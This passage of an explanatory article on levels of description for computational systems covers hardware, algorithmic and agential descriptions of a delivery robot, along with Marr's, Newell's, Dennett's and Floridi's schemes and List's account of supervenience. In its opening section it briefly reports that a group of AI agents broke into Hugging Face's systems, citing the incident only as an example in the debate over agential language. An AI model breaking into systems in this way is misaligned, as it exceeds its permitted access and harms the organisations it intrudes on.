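# Levels of description for computational systems: hardware, algorithms and agents

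## One machine and one person, described at several levels

A level of description is a set of concepts and distinctions used to describe a system. Most systems can be described at more than one level. An engineer can describe a computer by its circuits or by the program it runs. A doctor can describe an arm by its nerves and muscles, while the arm's owner explains its movements by what she is trying to do. Philosophers have long argued over how such descriptions fit together. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, for example, sorted the sciences into levels in 1958. Computers gave philosophers an unusually clear case, because the makers of a computer know its lowest levels thoroughly and still talk about what the machine is trying to do. A description in terms of beliefs, goals and choices is called an agential description.

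Many people think that a system cannot have goals if it is only an algorithm, a procedure that a computer carries out step by step. In September 2026 the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", a line quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). Mint's opinion column *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* made a similar point about a group of AI agents, programs that act by calling on other software, which had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to the column, "all they are really doing is running tool calls in a loop".

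The inference from mechanism to the absence of goals concerns levels of description, but not every objection to agential language depends on it. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to treating "probabilistic automation systems" as agents partly because the habit hides the people who build and use them. This objection is about the effects of the language, and it could be justified even if the agential description were accurate.

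The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects the inference. He argues that a low-level description of a system does not make a high-level description of it as an agent incorrect. His main comparison is with people, who are entirely biophysical systems, yet nobody takes this to show that people never vote for reasons. The claim is part of a larger argument in which free will requires that a system be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from and control what it does. List uses levels of description to address the first of these conditions. He also makes the stronger claim that, for some systems, describing them as agents may be necessary to explain their behaviour.

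### A closed road

Delivery robots are a common example in artificial intelligence. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes one in terms of whether it knows that a parcel has arrived and where a particular person is. Suppose such a robot is taking a parcel to 14 Mill Lane. Its usual route, along Bridge Street, is 400 metres long. At two minutes past ten it meets a barrier across Bridge Street, and within the same minute it turns left into Station Road, which gets it to Mill Lane in 650 metres.

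At the hardware level, light from the barrier strikes the camera's sensor and releases electric charge, which circuits convert into a pattern of voltages. Transistors wired together as logic gates switch billions of times. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends in a fixed way on its input voltages. A few memory cells change from a low voltage to a high one. The current to the right wheel's motor rises above the current to the left wheel's, and the robot turns left. With enough detail, this account would describe the physics completely.

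At the algorithmic level, the program stores a map as a list of junctions, the streets that join them, and the length of each street. When an image-recognition routine returns the result "barrier", the program marks Bridge Street as closed and runs its route search again from the robot's current junction. The search adds up the street lengths along each open route and returns the shortest route, which begins with Station Road.

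The agential description is much shorter. The robot wants to reach 14 Mill Lane and believes that Bridge Street is closed and that Station Road also leads there, so it takes Station Road. This description does not specify how the robot worked out the detour. A robot from another manufacturer, with a different search method and a map stored in a different form, could fit the same description.

The three accounts describe the same stretch of behaviour by one robot, and none of them refers to a small driver inside the machine who has the beliefs while the circuits do the work. The robot itself is not a "high-level" or "low-level" object. As List (2022) points out in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, a computer has both physical and computational properties, so there is no clear answer to which level it belongs to until one says which properties are of interest. Size does not determine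 the level either, so a wheel does not belong to a lower level of description just because it is smaller than the robot.

### A raised arm

A committee votes on a motion, and one member raises her arm. In biophysical terms, neurons in the motor areas of her brain fire, signals travel down the spinal cord and along the nerves to her shoulder, muscle fibres contract, and her arm goes up. In agential terms, she wants the motion to pass, believes that raising her arm at that moment will count as a "yes", and raises it intending to vote.

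The biophysical account is useful to a surgeon repairing a damaged nerve. The secretary recording the votes needs to know only that the person voted rather than stretched, and anyone who wants to know why the motion passed will ask about her reasons. List uses the same case to analyse what causes an action. Both descriptions are familiar, and people move between them without feeling any contradiction. A critic who says the robot has no goals because it is "only transistors" therefore needs to explain why people can have goals if they are "only neurons".

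### The working vocabulary

A small part of the robot's memory is enough to define five terms that recur in arguments about levels. Suppose the robot guards against faults by using three memory cells to record whether Bridge Street is open or closed, and its program goes by the majority. Each cell is either charged (1) or uncharged (0), so there are eight possible patterns. Four of them (111, 110, 101 and 011) count as "closed", and the rest count as "open".

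List defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories for describing or explaining the world. A higher level has fewer distinctions than a lower one. For example, an engineer at the hardware level can tell 111 from 110 using the concept of a charged cell, but a programmer who speaks only of "open" and "closed" cannot.

*Coarse-graining* is the grouping that produces the higher level. Here it sorts the eight patterns into two groups and treats each group as a single state. Mathematicians call this sorting a partition and the groups equivalence classes. Two patterns are equivalent if they count as the same state at the higher level. The eight patterns also result from coarse-graining, since a real cell can hold a continuous range of voltages, which the engineer has divided into "charged" and "uncharged".

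When levels are ordered by coarse-graining, some are neither higher nor lower than each other. List gives the example of biology and geology, which may each be higher than physics without either being higher than the other. Similarly, describing a robot by its temperature and describing it by its program are both coarser than the full physical description, but neither is higher than the other, because a robot's temperature doesn't determine its program and its program doesn't determine its temperature.

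Higher-level facts *supervene* on lower-level facts if the higher-level facts cannot differ without some difference in the lower-level facts. For example, the record cannot change from "open" to "closed" unless at least one of the three cells changes. The dependence need not hold in the other direction. The third cell can lose its charge, turning 111 into 110, and the record still reads "closed". List represents supervenience as a function *s* from the set of lower-level worlds to the set of higher-level worlds. For the memory, *s*(111) = closed, *s*(110) = closed and *s*(100) = open. Each pattern maps to exactly one value, and at least one pattern maps to each value. Defenders of the agential description would usually say that the robot's beliefs depend in the same way on the physical facts about the robot and its surroundings.

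*Multiple realisability* means that several different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state, as four patterns produce "closed". List treats this as common in supervenience but not part of its definition, since a function may also pair states one to one. The lower-level states can even be made of different materials. Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft, built logic gates inside the video game *Age of Empires II* in which a goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. He assembled a neural network from these gates, according to IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026). De Wynter meant the goats as a joke against describing language models in human terms, but they also illustrate multiple realisability. With enough goats, the robot's route search could run on them too, though very slowly.

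One level is *reducible* to another if some rule translates every sentence of the higher-level language into an equivalent lower-level sentence while preserving logical relations such as negation and consistency. This is easy for the toy memory. "The record reads closed" becomes "at least two of the three cells are charged", and its negation becomes "fewer than two are charged". Translating "the robot believes that Bridge Street is closed" is much harder, because the translation would have to cover every arrangement of matter that could amount to that belief, including other memory layouts, other programs and perhaps animals. Supervenience does not supply such a translation. Someone can accept that every difference in belief requires a physical difference and still doubt that anyone could state, in physical terms, what all the believers have in common.

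### The two places of the algorithm

An algorithmic description of the robot's route search is at a lower level than a description of beliefs and goals but well above a description of voltages, even though "algorithmic" sounds like the lowest level in ordinary usage. Terms such as "junction", "street" and "shortest route" do not occur in the physics of a transistor, and the same search can run on many kinds of chip.

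The literature does not always distinguish the two comparisons. List calls the algorithmic description of an AI system "low-level", and a few sentences later places software at a higher level than the flow of electricity through microchips. Later in the paper, the micro-level consists of binary operations in logic gates. These uses are consistent because "high" and "low" are relative, like "north" and "south", but a reader who takes them as fixed labels will be confused.

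A critic who calls the robot "only an algorithm" has already ignored the transistors and accepted a coarse-grained description as a correct account of the machine. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a similar point about large language models (LLMs), programs trained to continue a text one chunk, or token, at a time. They ask why, if such a model is "just" a next-token predictor, it is not just a number cruncher, since its underlying operations involve a great deal of linear algebra. Anyone who reduces one description to another has to explain why they stop at a particular level.

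The critic can reply that engineers get from an algorithm to a chip with a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for that particular chip. Nothing comparable turns "it wants to reach Mill Lane" into lines of code. This difference is real, but it is a more specific objection than "only an algorithm", and the critic would still have to show why a description without such a translation should count as false.

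### Three questions

People often conflate three questions when they argue about machines and goals. One, the question of *consistency*, is whether the hardware or algorithmic description and the agential description of the same minute can both be correct. By saying "only", the critic assumes that they cannot, and List's reply targets this assumption.

Even if they can, the agential description may still be false. Someone might say that the robot took the detour because it is fond of trains and wanted to pass the station. The fact that the robot runs on transistors does not rule this out, just as the fact that a person runs on neurons does not rule out a fondness for trains. But the explanation is a bad one, because the robot takes Station Road only when Bridge Street is blocked. Removing one objection to agential descriptions in general does not show which of them, if any, are correct.

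The remaining question is whether the agential description is needed. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, a software engineer's essay, Goedecke (2026) accepts that the facts of the Hugging Face break-in fit both an explanation in terms of agents pursuing goals and one in terms of algorithms conditioned by training. He prefers the first because he thinks it better predicts the agents' cooperation. But he adds that treating AI systems as human-like need not involve claims about their internal mental states, and compares it with saying that Amazon "wants" something. On this view, a description might be useful without being literally true. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) likewise finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but warns against reading its responses as evidence of real belief.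 List goes further, arguing that if explaining a system well requires treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one.

List's test for whether a system needs to be viewed as an agent differs between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the preprint, List (2024), *Can AI systems have free will?*, the test is whether viewing the system as a choosing agent is "explanatorily indispensable". The later version requires "good explanatory reasons", which is easier to satisfy, though it also says that the agential view should be clearly superior to the alternatives. By that standard the delivery robot is a doubtful case. List denies that a chess computer has to be viewed as an agent, because a rule that assigns the next position to each position on the board explains its play equally well. Similarly, anyone with the robot's map and search rule can work out that it will take Station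 Road without mentioning a belief. The robot is therefore a weak example for the question of need, though it remains a good one for the question of consistency.

Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences from its own point of view, is a separate question from these three. The Associated Press's list includes both "feel" and "want", which raise different issues. According to the Russian-language article *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin objected to the rule on roughly these grounds, arguing that words for mental states can describe behaviour without asserting human consciousness, and pointed to an AP film review that had used human terms for the robot Optimus Prime. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which Shevlin co-wrote, similarly treats beliefs and desires as less demanding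 to ascribe than conscious experience.

List also separates agency from consciousness. He defines agency by what an outside observer could establish, so a system could in principle have beliefs, goals and choices without experiencing anything. He acknowledges that some philosophers hold that nothing can have genuine beliefs or act as an agent without being conscious. If they are right, a robot without experiences has no beliefs about Bridge Street, but that is because it lacks experience, not because it can also be described as an algorithm.

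## Marr's, Newell's and Dennett's divisions into levels

The three descriptions of the delivery robot combine ideas from several fields. "Hardware" and "algorithm" are terms from engineering and the study of vision, while philosophers did much of the work on describing machines by their beliefs and goals. Between 1971 and 2004, writers in these fields proposed at least four ways of sorting the descriptions of a single system. The proposals differ over what a level is, and not all of them include beliefs and goals, but they look so similar that people often treat them as one scheme with different labels.

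### Marr's cash register

David Marr studied how brains and computers get information about the world from images. In his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that researchers had described neurons and written programs without first analysing the problem that vision solves. He illustrated the missing analysis with a supermarket cash register, and thought that understanding the machine required describing it at three levels.

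The *computational* level covers what the device computes and why that computation suits its task. A cash register does addition, which takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7, whether they are in Arabic or Roman numerals. Marr argues that the register should add prices rather than multiply them because only addition meets the conditions for billing customers correctly. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which the cashier enters the goods should not change the bill. A customer who sorts the goods into two piles and pays for each separately should pay the same total, and one who returns an item should get its price back.

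The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the device does the computation. A designer has to choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure for operating on them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and each form makes some operations easier than others. Multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals. A procedure for addition might be to add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9.

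The *hardware implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register made of transistors and a child with a pencil may both add from right to left and carry, using the same algorithm in very different materials. Marr also mentions a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Hillis and Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Marr thought that these levels constrain one another only loosely, so some phenomena have explanations at only one or two of them. The physical mechanisms of vision largely explain the afterimage that a person sees after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. A network of neurons with two stable states must be part of the explanation for the flipping, but Marr expected few people to be satisfied with an account that left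 out the two three-dimensional shapes that fit the drawing.

By the "goal" of a computation, Marr means the function computed and its suitability for the task. A cash register has a goal in this sense, though it doesn't want anything. We can also describe the delivery robot's route search at the computational level without ascribing a desire to the robot. The search takes a map, a list of closed streets and two junctions, and returns the shortest open route, which suits the task because short trips get parcels to customers sooner.

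The same holds for systems that learn. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied Marr's levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, they describe its goal as producing actions that maximise a numerical reward. They use the levels to clarify a common complaint, that the program doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. The complaint may be about the goal, because the researchers set the program to collect reward, not to discover objects. Or it may be about the implementation, because the program's neural network encodes images in a way that doesn't separate objects. Neither version depends on whether the trained program wants points. Hamrick and Mohamed also treat DQN's image-processing part as a system with three levels of its own, so something that is implementation for the whole program has a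 computational level when studied separately.

### Newell's stack of machine levels

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked in *The Knowledge Level* (1981) what a program has when it has knowledge. His answer began with the levels that computer engineers already used. At the device level, a computer consists of electrons and magnetic domains; at the circuit level, currents and voltages; at the logic level, bits; and at the symbol (or program) level, symbolic expressions such as lists of names. Each level has its own kinds of parts, rules for assembling them, and laws that determine how the assembled system behaves.

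According to Newell, engineers can define each level in two ways. They can define it in its own terms, so a programmer doesn't need to know about logic circuits. They can also define it by showing how a system at the level below provides everything the higher level requires. Newell calls this "reduction", but it is weaker than reducibility as defined earlier, because it doesn't require a translation that covers every possible way of building the higher level.

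Newell concluded that computer levels reflect the way the physical world is and do not depend on an observer's point of view. We can ignore any object's colour and record its mass, but an arbitrary tangle of electronic parts may have no description in terms of bits, because its voltages might not settle into two clearly separate ranges. Only some circuits are logic circuits, and only some of those run programs.

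He then proposed another level, the *knowledge level*, immediately above the symbol level. Describing a system at this level means treating it as an agent with a body, possible actions, goals and knowledge. The agent's law of behaviour is the *principle of rationality*, which holds that if an agent knows an action will achieve one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Knowledge in this sense can be false, and Newell acknowledges that philosophers would call it belief.

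At the symbol level, knowledge of this kind corresponds to stored data together with the processes that use the data. Newell gives the example of a chess position. A player might need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so a move later, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without end. No finite memory could contain all the answers, so a chess program works them out as it needs them. Similarly, the delivery robot's map may not record that Station Road leads to Mill Lane in 650 metres, but the search can derive this from the lengths of several streets.

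The principle of rationality often doesn't determine what an agent will do. Suppose the robot knows of two detours to Mill Lane. The principle selects both, since both reach the goal. If the robot also has the goal of keeping its trips short, it should prefer the shorter detour under Newell's rule that an agent prefers to satisfy two goals at once. But if the detours are equally long, the choice may depend on a fact about the symbol level, such as which street the program examines first.

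Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behaviour may be explainable only at a lower level. He illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows which door of an arena hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, whom her lover will marry if he opens that door. She signals to him which door to choose, but the story ends without revealing which one it was. Her goals conflict and there may be no higher goal that resolves the conflict, so even a complete list of what she knows and wants might not determine her choice. An observer working at the knowledge level can reliably predict that a person can find her own bedroom, but not whether she will remember a telephone number she has just looked up. Newell accepted this incompleteness because an observer can often find out what an agent knows and wants without knowing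 anything about its internal processing.

### Dennett's chess computer

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) had distinguished three strategies that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its moves. He called these strategies *stances*.

In the *physical stance*, the player works out the next move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many relevant physical variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

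From the *design stance*, the player predicts the computer's move from its design, including its program, and assumes that each part will do its job. A player who follows the program's instructions by hand can predict the move without knowing what the chips are made of. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions.

From the *intentional stance*, the player also assumes that the design is as good as possible for its purpose. She ascribes goals and information to the computer and works out the most rational move given these and the rules of chess. If she threatens its queen, she expects it to protect the queen or get something better in return. This method can fail because the program has a weakness, because she is wrong about its information, or because the computer is better than she is at finding the best move. Dennett still thought it was the only manageable way to predict the best chess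 computers of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to follow. List denies that explaining their play requires describing them as agents.

Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person can adopt the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradicting herself. Her predictions are the same whether she speaks of the computer's beliefs or its "belief-analogues". In this early paper Dennett therefore set aside whether the computer really has beliefs, a question he and his critics later debated.

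Dennett also pointed out that a theory that describes one part of a brain as sending a message to another assumes that the receiving part can understand messages, and so takes for granted some of the intelligence it should explain. He compared this to a loan, which the theorist can repay by replacing the message-reader with simpler mechanisms until no part needs any understanding. In his view, artificial intelligence researchers work this way when they begin with a problem such as getting a computer to consider the right information and end with a program that does it.

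Newell thought that he and Dennett were characterising the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same role in both accounts. But he objected that Dennett kept the levels "in the eye of the beholder", whereas Newell proposed the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could be false. On Newell's view, someone who ascribes beliefs to the robot's left wheel makes a false claim, because the wheel has no knowledge level. Dennett's 1971 definition supports only the weaker criticism that treating the wheel as rational is a poor way to predict what it will do.

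### Floridi and Sanders's method of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, made the observer's choice explicit. In their *method of abstraction*, an observer first lists the features of a system she will consider and the values each can have. They call this list a level of abstraction. For the delivery robot, one list might contain its location and direction of travel, and another the contents of every memory cell.

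Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an immediate prompt from outside, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. Beliefs, desires and rationality are not among the conditions.

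Whether a system meets these criteria can depend on what the observer records. A program that learns noughts and crosses by playing seems adaptable to someone who records only its moves, because after some practice it responds differently to the same position. Someone who also records the code and every stored number sees that the program updates those numbers by a rule that never changes. At that level, the program isn't adaptable and so doesn't count as an agent. Floridi and Sanders can accept both verdicts, since each is relative to a stated level, but they would reject an unqualified claim that the program is, or isn't, an agent.

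### Where the schemes fail to match

*The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (2014) describes Marr's and Newell's levels as strikingly similar. It pairs Marr's hardware level with Newell's device level and treats Marr's computational theory and Newell's knowledge level as two accounts of the highest level. The levels match less neatly in the table, which sorts five descriptions of the delivery robot.

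| Description | Marr | Newell | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot wants to reach Mill Lane and believes that Bridge Street is closed | No separate level | Knowledge level | Intentional stance |
| The robot computes the shortest open route, because short trips save time | Computational level | No separate level | Mostly the design stance |
| The program searches a stored list of junctions and streets | Representation and algorithm | Symbol level | Design stance |
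| Registers and logic gates process bits | Hardware implementation | Logic level | Design stance |
| Transistors carry currents at particular voltages | Hardware implementation | Circuit and device levels | Physical stance, or design stance if the observer assumes that each part works |
| *What a level is* | *A set of questions about a device* | *A kind of system that engineers can build* | *A strategy for predicting behaviour* |

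The three schemes differ most at the top level. Newell's and Dennett's top levels assume that the system is rational and ascribe goals to it, but Marr's computational level applies equally to things nobody would call agents, such as a cash register or a process in the eye. Describing a system as an agent therefore involves more than specifying the function it computes. Someone who moves from "this program maximises reward" to "this program wants reward" has switched from Marr's scheme to Dennett's and needs to justify the switch.

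Dennett's design stance covers several of the lower rows. He allows the functional parts in a design to be strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors, so the stance extends from Marr's algorithmic level well into Marr's hardware level. The design stance differs from the physical stance in assuming that parts work properly, and neither Marr nor Newell uses that assumption to separate levels. The same transistor comes under the design stance when someone predicts what it should do, and under the physical stance when someone predicts what it will do if it is faulty.

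The table has no column for Floridi and Sanders because their method doesn't fix the number of levels. Any description in the table could serve as one of their levels of abstraction if an observer first stated precisely what she was recording.

### Changes of grain and changes of context

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that Marr's scheme conflates two ways of changing a description. The first changes the grain, by breaking an operation into smaller ones or grouping small ones into a larger one. The second changes the context, by describing a part in terms of its role in a larger system or by ignoring that role.

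A valve that controls the flow of air in an engine is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets in the carburettor and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a choke rather than a valve brings in its surroundings without changing the level of detail. McClamrock finds the same difference between machine language, the raw numbers that a processor works on, and assembly language, which gives each number a readable name. The translation between them is almost one to one, so the level of detail doesn't change. But the same number may be a command at one place in a program and a quantity to be added at another, and the assembly-language name shows which.

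Marr's step from the computational to the algorithmic level makes both changes. "The cash register adds the prices" becomes a series of smaller operations on digits, which is a change of grain. The description also no longer refers to prices, or even to numbers, but only to symbols and rules for rearranging them, which is a change of context. Since the two changes can occur separately, McClamrock sees no reason for there to be exactly three levels. A program in the language Lisp may run as machine language, which runs on logic gates, so a computer can have several algorithmic levels. How many a brain has is an empirical question. McClamrock keeps Marr's trio as three kinds of question to ask about any of these levels: what its procedure is, what that procedure contributes to the larger system and what carries out its basic steps.

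He thought this would have prevented at least one dispute. In 1985, the psychologist Broadbent argued that McClelland and Rumelhart's models, which are networks of simple connected units, only described the implementation of mental processes, while standard psychological theories described the algorithm. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were the algorithm, and so competed directly with the standard theories. If a system can have several algorithmic levels, both sides could be describing one of them.

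Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, defend all three of Marr's levels. They treat them as levels of *analysis*, each contributing something the others lack, rather than as layers of parts and wholes. On their reading, the computational level brings in the system's environment. Marr asked both what a system computes and why, and they think most commentators have ignored the why.

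Their main example is a group of neurons that helps to control eye movements. The neurons receive signals that encode how fast the eye is moving and produce signals that encode where it should be. To get from velocity to position, they have to add up the velocity over time, which is the mathematical operation of integration. If *v* is the eye's velocity and *x* its position, then

*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *v*(*u*) d*u*.

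An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second, for example, ends up 2 degrees from where it started. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that this equation holds for the eye itself as well as for the signals. The neurons compute an integral because position is the integral of velocity, and a network that computed a different function would send the eye to the wrong place. This reason involves the eye, so one couldn't find it by studying the network alone. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, theorists also used the relation between velocity and position to discover what the network does. Experiments had shown that it turned velocity signals into position signals, so they knew to look for integration.

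They argue that the algorithmic level also adds something that a complete list of parts leaves out. Suppose that X and Y suppress each other. Across a wide range of conditions, this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls to a much lower value. Biologists have found it among genes in cells, and the same explanation would apply to other things connected in this way. A researcher without the general principle would have to simulate each case from scratch.

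McClamrock and these defenders of Marr disagree less than they seem to. McClamrock wants to separate questions about context from questions about grain, and the defenders identify the computational level with questions about the environment. However, Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr never explicitly described the computational level in terms of a structure shared by a system and its environment, so their defence partly reconstructs his view.

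### What a state is about

Context matters particularly for beliefs, because what a belief is about usually lies outside the believer. Suppose that the delivery robot's map identifies streets by number, and that Bridge Street is number 7. The manufacturer sells an identical robot in another town with the same layout and street lengths, but where number 7 is Canal Road. At two minutes past ten both robots meet a barrier, and the same memory cells in each switch from low to high voltage. It is natural to say that one robot believes Bridge Street is closed and the other believes Canal Road is closed, but no examination of their circuits would reveal this difference.

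In 1975, Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about people. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In his view, a person there who says "water" refers to that liquid, even if she is internally the same as an English speaker on Earth in every relevant way. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of a person's thoughts can also depend on how other people in her community use words.

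If such arguments are right, what a robot believes doesn't supervene on its internal state alone. It may still supervene on the internal state together with the surroundings and perhaps the history of both. List's function *s* allows for this because it takes whole lower-level worlds as input. A function that took only the contents of a robot's memory would give both robots the same belief.

One objection is that the difference does not affect behaviour, since both robots turn left. We could explain the turn by classifying both robots' beliefs in the same way, perhaps as "the street ahead is closed". Jerry Fodor similarly argued that psychology should classify mental states without regard to their surroundings. McClamrock replies that a thing can depend on its context at one level but not at another. The chemistry of a stretch of DNA depends only on its local structure, but its role as a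 gene depends on its position among the rest of the genetic material. Both robots' motors do the same thing, but only one robot avoids Bridge Street, and a dispatcher needs to know that to explain why its parcel is late.

None of the schemes explains how a state comes to be about a particular street. Newell admits that the knowledge level assumes this relation, and he leaves the explanation to the symbol level and the levels below. His computer levels are poorly suited to explaining it on their own, because they describe machines and not the places where machines operate. He points out that an aeroplane carrying an onboard computer has no description in terms of registers and bits.

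### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Marr, McClamrock, and Bechtel and Shagrir all doubted that a researcher could work out a system's algorithm by examining its hardware alone. According to McClamrock, Oatley imagined in 1980 that explorers find a microcomputer on a distant planet and try various research techniques on it without knowing what it is. Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out something close to this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a processor whose workings they already knew, so they could check the results.

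The processor was the MOS 6502, which the Apple I and Commodore 64 used. The Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of a chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. From this they built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The simulation is accurate enough to run old video games, and Jonas and Kording used three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as "behaviours" of the chip.

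Electrical engineering students learn how such a processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. To add two numbers, for example, it sends them from registers, which are small stores for numbers, to a unit that adds them. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this description they could recover with their methods.

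Jonas and Kording first looked at the wiring. An algorithm that groups brain cells by their connections had already sorted some of the chip's transistors into several "types". One type contained transistors that hold a stored value. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, and another controlled how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The method found real structure, but all the transistors are physically of one type, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry. They concluded that the analysis left them far from understanding how the processor works.

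They then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study animals with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two games. Some of these affected a single game, but they belong to circuits for simple functions such as addition, which different games use in different ways. A researcher who knew nothing else might have wrongly concluded that one was a *Donkey Kong* transistor, specific to that game. Jonas and Kording thought the results were unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

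Marr had made a related point about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* quotes his remark that finding such a cell would show that it exists, but not why.

Jonas and Kording also examined when individual transistors switched, how the activity of different transistors was related, the average activity of local areas, connections estimated from activity, and recordings of the whole chip at once. Many of these measurements looked surprisingly similar to measurements of brains. The methods revealed structure in the data but not the chip's hierarchy of instructions, registers, adders and gates. Jonas and Kording took this as a warning that larger datasets alone may not explain how brains process information.

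Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are more robust and redundant than a processor, that neurons behave partly at random, and that a large mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. These differences could make a processor a poor stand-in for a brain, but Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the two should have made the chip *easier* to understand, since it is small, deterministic and completely open to experiment. A more serious objection is that a video game uses many of the processor's functions at once, so damage to one adder can make a whole game fail. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They add that the same difficulty affects neuroscientists, who can rarely get an animal to do something that uses only one function of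 its brain.

The experiment therefore counts against one way of moving up from the hardware, in which researchers collect data about parts and look for patterns without a hypothesis about what the whole does. It doesn't show that nobody could work out the algorithm from the circuits. A hypothesis would help, McClamrock argues, because a person needs some idea of what a machine does to know which of its physical properties matter. Someone who took a computer for a radio transmitter would study the high-frequency signals that its transistors emit when they switch, and would ignore the difference between the voltages for 0 and 1.

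A higher-level description can exist even when an analysis fails to find it. The simulation contained only the wiring and the behaviour of the transistors, yet it ran *Space Invaders*. Connecting the transistors in that way was enough to produce registers and adders, so nobody had to add them separately.

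## How a higher level depends on a lower one

In Jonas and Kording's simulated processor, the facts about the transistors determined the facts about the registers and adders. This leaves open whether anyone could translate statements about adders, let alone beliefs, into statements about transistors, and whether the higher level follows laws of its own. List has developed a formal framework that separates these questions. He also uses it to argue that an agent can have several options open even if its circuits can do only one thing.

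### Groupings and languages

List (2019), in *Levels*, makes the idea of coarse-graining precise. Any way of sorting a set of possibilities into groups gives a level, and one level is higher than another if it merges some of the other's groups and splits none of them. For example, grouping the eight patterns in the delivery robot's memory by how many cells are charged gives a level between the patterns and the majority record. List requires the maps between levels to chain together, so mapping 110 to "two charged" and then to the majority record must give the same result, "closed", as mapping 110 directly to the majority record.

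Levels have only a *partial order*, since some pairs, such as a robot's temperature and its program, have no ranking. Oppenheim and Putnam's 1958 scheme was a single ladder from elementary particles up to social groups, but List's framework also allows levels to branch like a tree. It doesn't require a lowest level either, so every level could have a finer one below it. List notes that scientists who thought they had reached the bottom have so far found something finer.

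A grouping can count as a level in this sense without being much use for explaining anything. List points out that such groupings match what the philosopher David Lewis called subject matters. One of Lewis's examples was the seventeenth century, which puts two possible worlds in the same group if their seventeenth centuries are exact duplicates.

A grouping also doesn't specify how to put its distinctions into words, so List gives a second definition, in which a level comes with a language. In this definition, a language is a set of sentences in which every sentence has a negation, together with a rule for which sets of sentences are consistent. A *world* at that level corresponds to a consistent set of sentences that would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added. It settles all and only the questions that the language can express. A world in the language of beliefs and goals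 settles whether the robot believes that Bridge Street is closed, but not whether the robot's third memory cell has lost its charge.

List's function *s*, the supervenience map, also gives each higher-level sentence φ a lower-level counterpart, which is the set of all lower-level worlds that *s* sends to a world where φ is true:

*s*⁻¹([φ]) = {*w* : φ is true at *s*(*w*)}.

For "the record reads closed", this set is {111, 110, 101, 011}. The higher-level sentence is reducible if some sentence in the lower-level language is true in exactly those worlds.

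### Dependence without translation

If a complete translation exists, supervenience follows. To prove this, List takes any lower-level world and collects every higher-level sentence whose translation is true there. Because the translation preserves negation and consistency, these sentences form a complete higher-level world, so the lower-level world determines a higher-level one.

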